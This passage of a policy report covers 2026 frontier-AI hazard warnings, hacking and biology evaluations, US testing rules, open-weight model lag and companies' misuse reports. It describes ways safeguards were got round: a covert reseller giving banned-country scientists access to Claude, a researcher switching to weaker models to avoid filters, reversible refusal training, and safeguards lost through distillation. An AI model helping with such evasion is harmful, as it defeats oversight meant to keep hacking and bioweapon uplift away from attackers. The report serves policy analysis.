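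Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench but never got as far as running an attacker's own code, which the best models did for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

The institutes produced a useful warning in a week, before Moonshot took the irreversible step of publishing the model's weights. Moonshot went ahead anyway, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. That may have been reasonable given how far the model was behind the best ones, but neither institute's findings obliged Moonshot to wait.

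The European Union waited longer for access to Mythos. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 June. That was eight weeks after the model went to its first partners.

### The US order and the June directive

President Trump signed an executive order on testing the most advanced AI models on 2 June 2026. The law firm Taft summarises the order in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

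News reports, such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the federal vetting window as a month before public release. In Taft's summary, the window comes before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then gave its partners the nine weeks that separated Mythos Preview from Fable 5, the public would wait about three months.

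The order is also meant to connect warnings to software fixes. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes a clearinghouse that would check flaws found with AI and coordinate the distribution of patches to hospitals, banks and utilities. It was due by 2 July. The clearinghouse could matter more than the 30 days, because learning of a danger does little good if the government has no way to get software fixed.

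Ten days after the order, the government took a much blunter measure, an export-control directive. Under it, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Both models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

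On 26 June, while both models were still suspended, OpenAI confirmed that only users vetted by the government would get GPT-5.6 at first. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it.

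Other governments rely more on reporting. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model passes a set threshold of training compute, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that a draft federal bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

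Most of these deadlines start with an incident or an amount of computing. A test result like OpenAI's on 7 August, which suggested great danger although nothing had gone wrong, would not trigger the deadline for an incident report. California comes closest to covering such a result, because large developers must send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

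### How much time a warning buys

Restricting a model protects people until somebody else offers the same ability without restrictions. For a model that stays behind filters, a rough estimate is:

time to prepare = time between the warning and release + lag of open-weight models

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag in hacking at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months.

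For Astra, the 27 days before release plus Epoch AI's figure for how far downloadable models lag come to between seven and eight months, so a downloadable model would match Astra between early March and early April 2027. By early December, defenders had used up about half of that time.

If the same lag held for Mythos Preview, a downloadable model would match it between 7 October and 7 November 2026. The lag may not hold for so large a jump, so such a model may not exist yet. The lag also depends on the skill. In July, Kimi K3 could occasionally finish the simulated network attack, which no model had done before April, but it scored less than half of Mythos Preview's 69% on ExploitBench.

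The table compares six to seven months with the time some common preparations take.

| Preparation | Typical time | Is six to seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a reported software flaw | Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, normally gives software makers 90 days | Usually for the maker, often not for the slowest users |
| Replacing cryptography | A 2022 US target was 2035; Anthropic and OpenAI now aim for the first half of 2027 | Only for organisations that treat it as an emergency |
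| Making a vaccine for a new disease | About 11 months for COVID-19, from the published genome to Britain's first authorisation | No |

Patching looks manageable because 90 days leaves users three or four months to install a fix, but the fix can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish a fix in the source code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes to the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A warning that leads to thousands of fixes therefore creates thousands of short periods when attackers know about a flaw and users are still exposed. Shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update may now help as much as finding more flaws.

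For cryptography, counting six to seven months from the joint statement gives June or early July 2027, about when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch. Most organisations have less expertise and older equipment, so they will probably take longer. This estimate is less certain than Astra's because the companies haven't disclosed when they found the weaknesses and the models that found them weren't public, so nobody outside the companies knows what date to count the lag from.

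The mismatch between warning and preparation is worst in biology. Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is for hacking, but the lag in biology may not be much longer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites a SaferAI assessment that put GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks. The model refused none of the dangerous requests in either area.

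A vaccine developer also can't start work when a model crosses a threshold, because the warning isn't about a particular disease. Governments can use the time for measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling masks, watching for outbreaks and getting DNA suppliers to check orders. Several of these take years to build from nothing, so a few months' warning helps a country much more if it has already started.

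### Why nobody can recall a downloadable model

On 12 June, Anthropic could switch off its two best models because they ran on computers it controlled or had contracts for. Moonshot couldn't switch off Kimi K3 after publishing the weights. Even if it deleted its own copy, changed the licence or published a safer version, everyone who had the original could keep using it.

The filters and account bans described above don't work when someone runs the model on a private computer, because there is no filter between the user and the model and no account to ban. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. They can also copy the model and pass it on, so finding one copy doesn't help much.

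Downloadable models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks costs $85 for two of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker, but an attacker who fails with it can afford to try again many times.

An open-weight developer's last chance to act on a warning is just before it publishes the weights. Z.ai seems to have recognised this with GLM-5.3. According to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, in August it delayed the weights to finish safety work and first offered the model to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes this as tiered access in controlled environments. By mid-October, Epoch AI was treating GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. A delay of up to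 two months gives defenders some time to prepare, but the developer still loses control of the model once the weights are published.

Copying can also shorten the lag. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including Z.ai, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contained little about hacking or biology, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use. If that continues, limited release both keeps a model from attackers for a while and makes it harder for competitors to copy.

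### Misuse reports are the last detector

If tests miss a capability, or a company releases the model anyway, the next sign of danger may come from how customers use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases of research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names and countries.

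In the first case, in May 2026, filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military institute, would have changed the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a service that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted governments and other AI companies, but the operator returned within days.

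In the second case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the filters on better models blocked this work, the researcher used Anthropic's weakest models for several weeks, mostly for help with planning and data analysis. Anthropic thinks these models gave little uplift.

The filters hindered users much less in the other cases. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and two research programmes on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unimpeded. In three of the five cases, Anthropic stepped in only after the model had done much of the work. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported the findings as blocked misuse, which describes the first case well but not these three.

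Anthropic designed the relevant filter to keep beginners from making known weapons, but the people it found were working scientists, several with state support, doing research that could lead to a treatment or a weapon. This is useful to testers because it suggests that the expert teams described in the higher biology thresholds resemble people who already want to use these models.

Misuse reports have gaps as a way to detect dangerous capabilities, though. A report shows what people tried, which may be far less than the model can do. It covers only one company's customers, and the service in the first case sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Nobody writes such reports about people running open-weight models at home. The reports also come out late, as with the first case, which Anthropic acted on in May and published in September.

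They can still reveal what tests leave out. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation that used AI to rebuild its malicious software automatically whenever security products detected it. Tests without active defenders would not have measured that skill. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now differ from others more in how they organise AI systems to work together than in their technical skill.

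### Does restricting access hurt defenders?

Every restriction also applies to people who would use the model well. A hospital's security team was not among the first partners for Mythos Preview, and a vaccine researcher using Fable 5 gets answers from an older model. If attackers will soon have an open-weight model, the restrictions may mostly hold back the people who obey them. Uren (2026) makes roughly this argument in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He agrees with a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments can no longer confine these abilities to people with good intentions.

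The argument was premature in June. A month later, Kimi K3, which was better at hacking than the best open-weight model of June, could not complete any exploits in the government test. The argument was stronger by October, after GLM-5.3's results on Firefox.

Restricted access can also help defenders who don't have access themselves. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including the hospital. The developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the limits on Mythos sounded necessary because the industry needed time to prepare. But the hospital still has to protect software that it wrote itself or that nobody maintains any more, which is a good reason to widen access quickly, as Anthropic did in October.

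Biology is harder, since no update protects everyone. Anthropic concludes from its misuse cases that a filter can't distinguish a treatment from a weapon in advanced research, and that such abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. But vetting would be hard too, because the bird flu researcher worked at a credible institution, and a programme that checked only for scientific credentials might have let that person in.

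### Can anyone check the warning?

Companies have an interest in the outcome of these decisions. OpenAI rated Astra, judged its own safeguards sufficient and released it two days after announcing both conclusions. Even a sincere company might be too easily satisfied when it wants to launch a product. In OpenAI's favour, it gave Astra the most severe rating available, and AISI's later tests were consistent with that rating. Outsiders have said much less about whether the safeguards were good enough, the judgement that allowed the release.

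Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein, a law professor, quotes this, points out that Amodei also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions, and describes the June directive as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". A power to block releases would be much easier to trust if the government published its standard in advance and explained its decisions.

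The US framework, by contrast, is becoming more secretive. Lawfare notes that the June order assigned the review to the security agencies instead of the civilian office that had been testing models. A LessWrong post, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, objects that most people at AI companies lack security clearances, so even they can't find out how the system works. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since a published hacking test shows attackers what works and lets developers train for it, but that hardly justifies hiding the rules.

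The cryptography warning gives the least detail of all. The companies disclosed no algorithms, methods or dates, yet they want the world to make an expensive change quickly. Outsiders have some reason to believe them. Two competitors reported separate discoveries and are paying to move their own systems early. Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the US, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

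Publishing cryptographic hashes is a partial remedy, which Anthropic used in April for flaws that software makers hadn't yet fixed. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from it, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can check that they match what it wrote months earlier. This proves when a company made a claim, but not that the claim was right. Until the details come out, an expert with no stake in the launch has to read them in private and say publicly whether they are correct.
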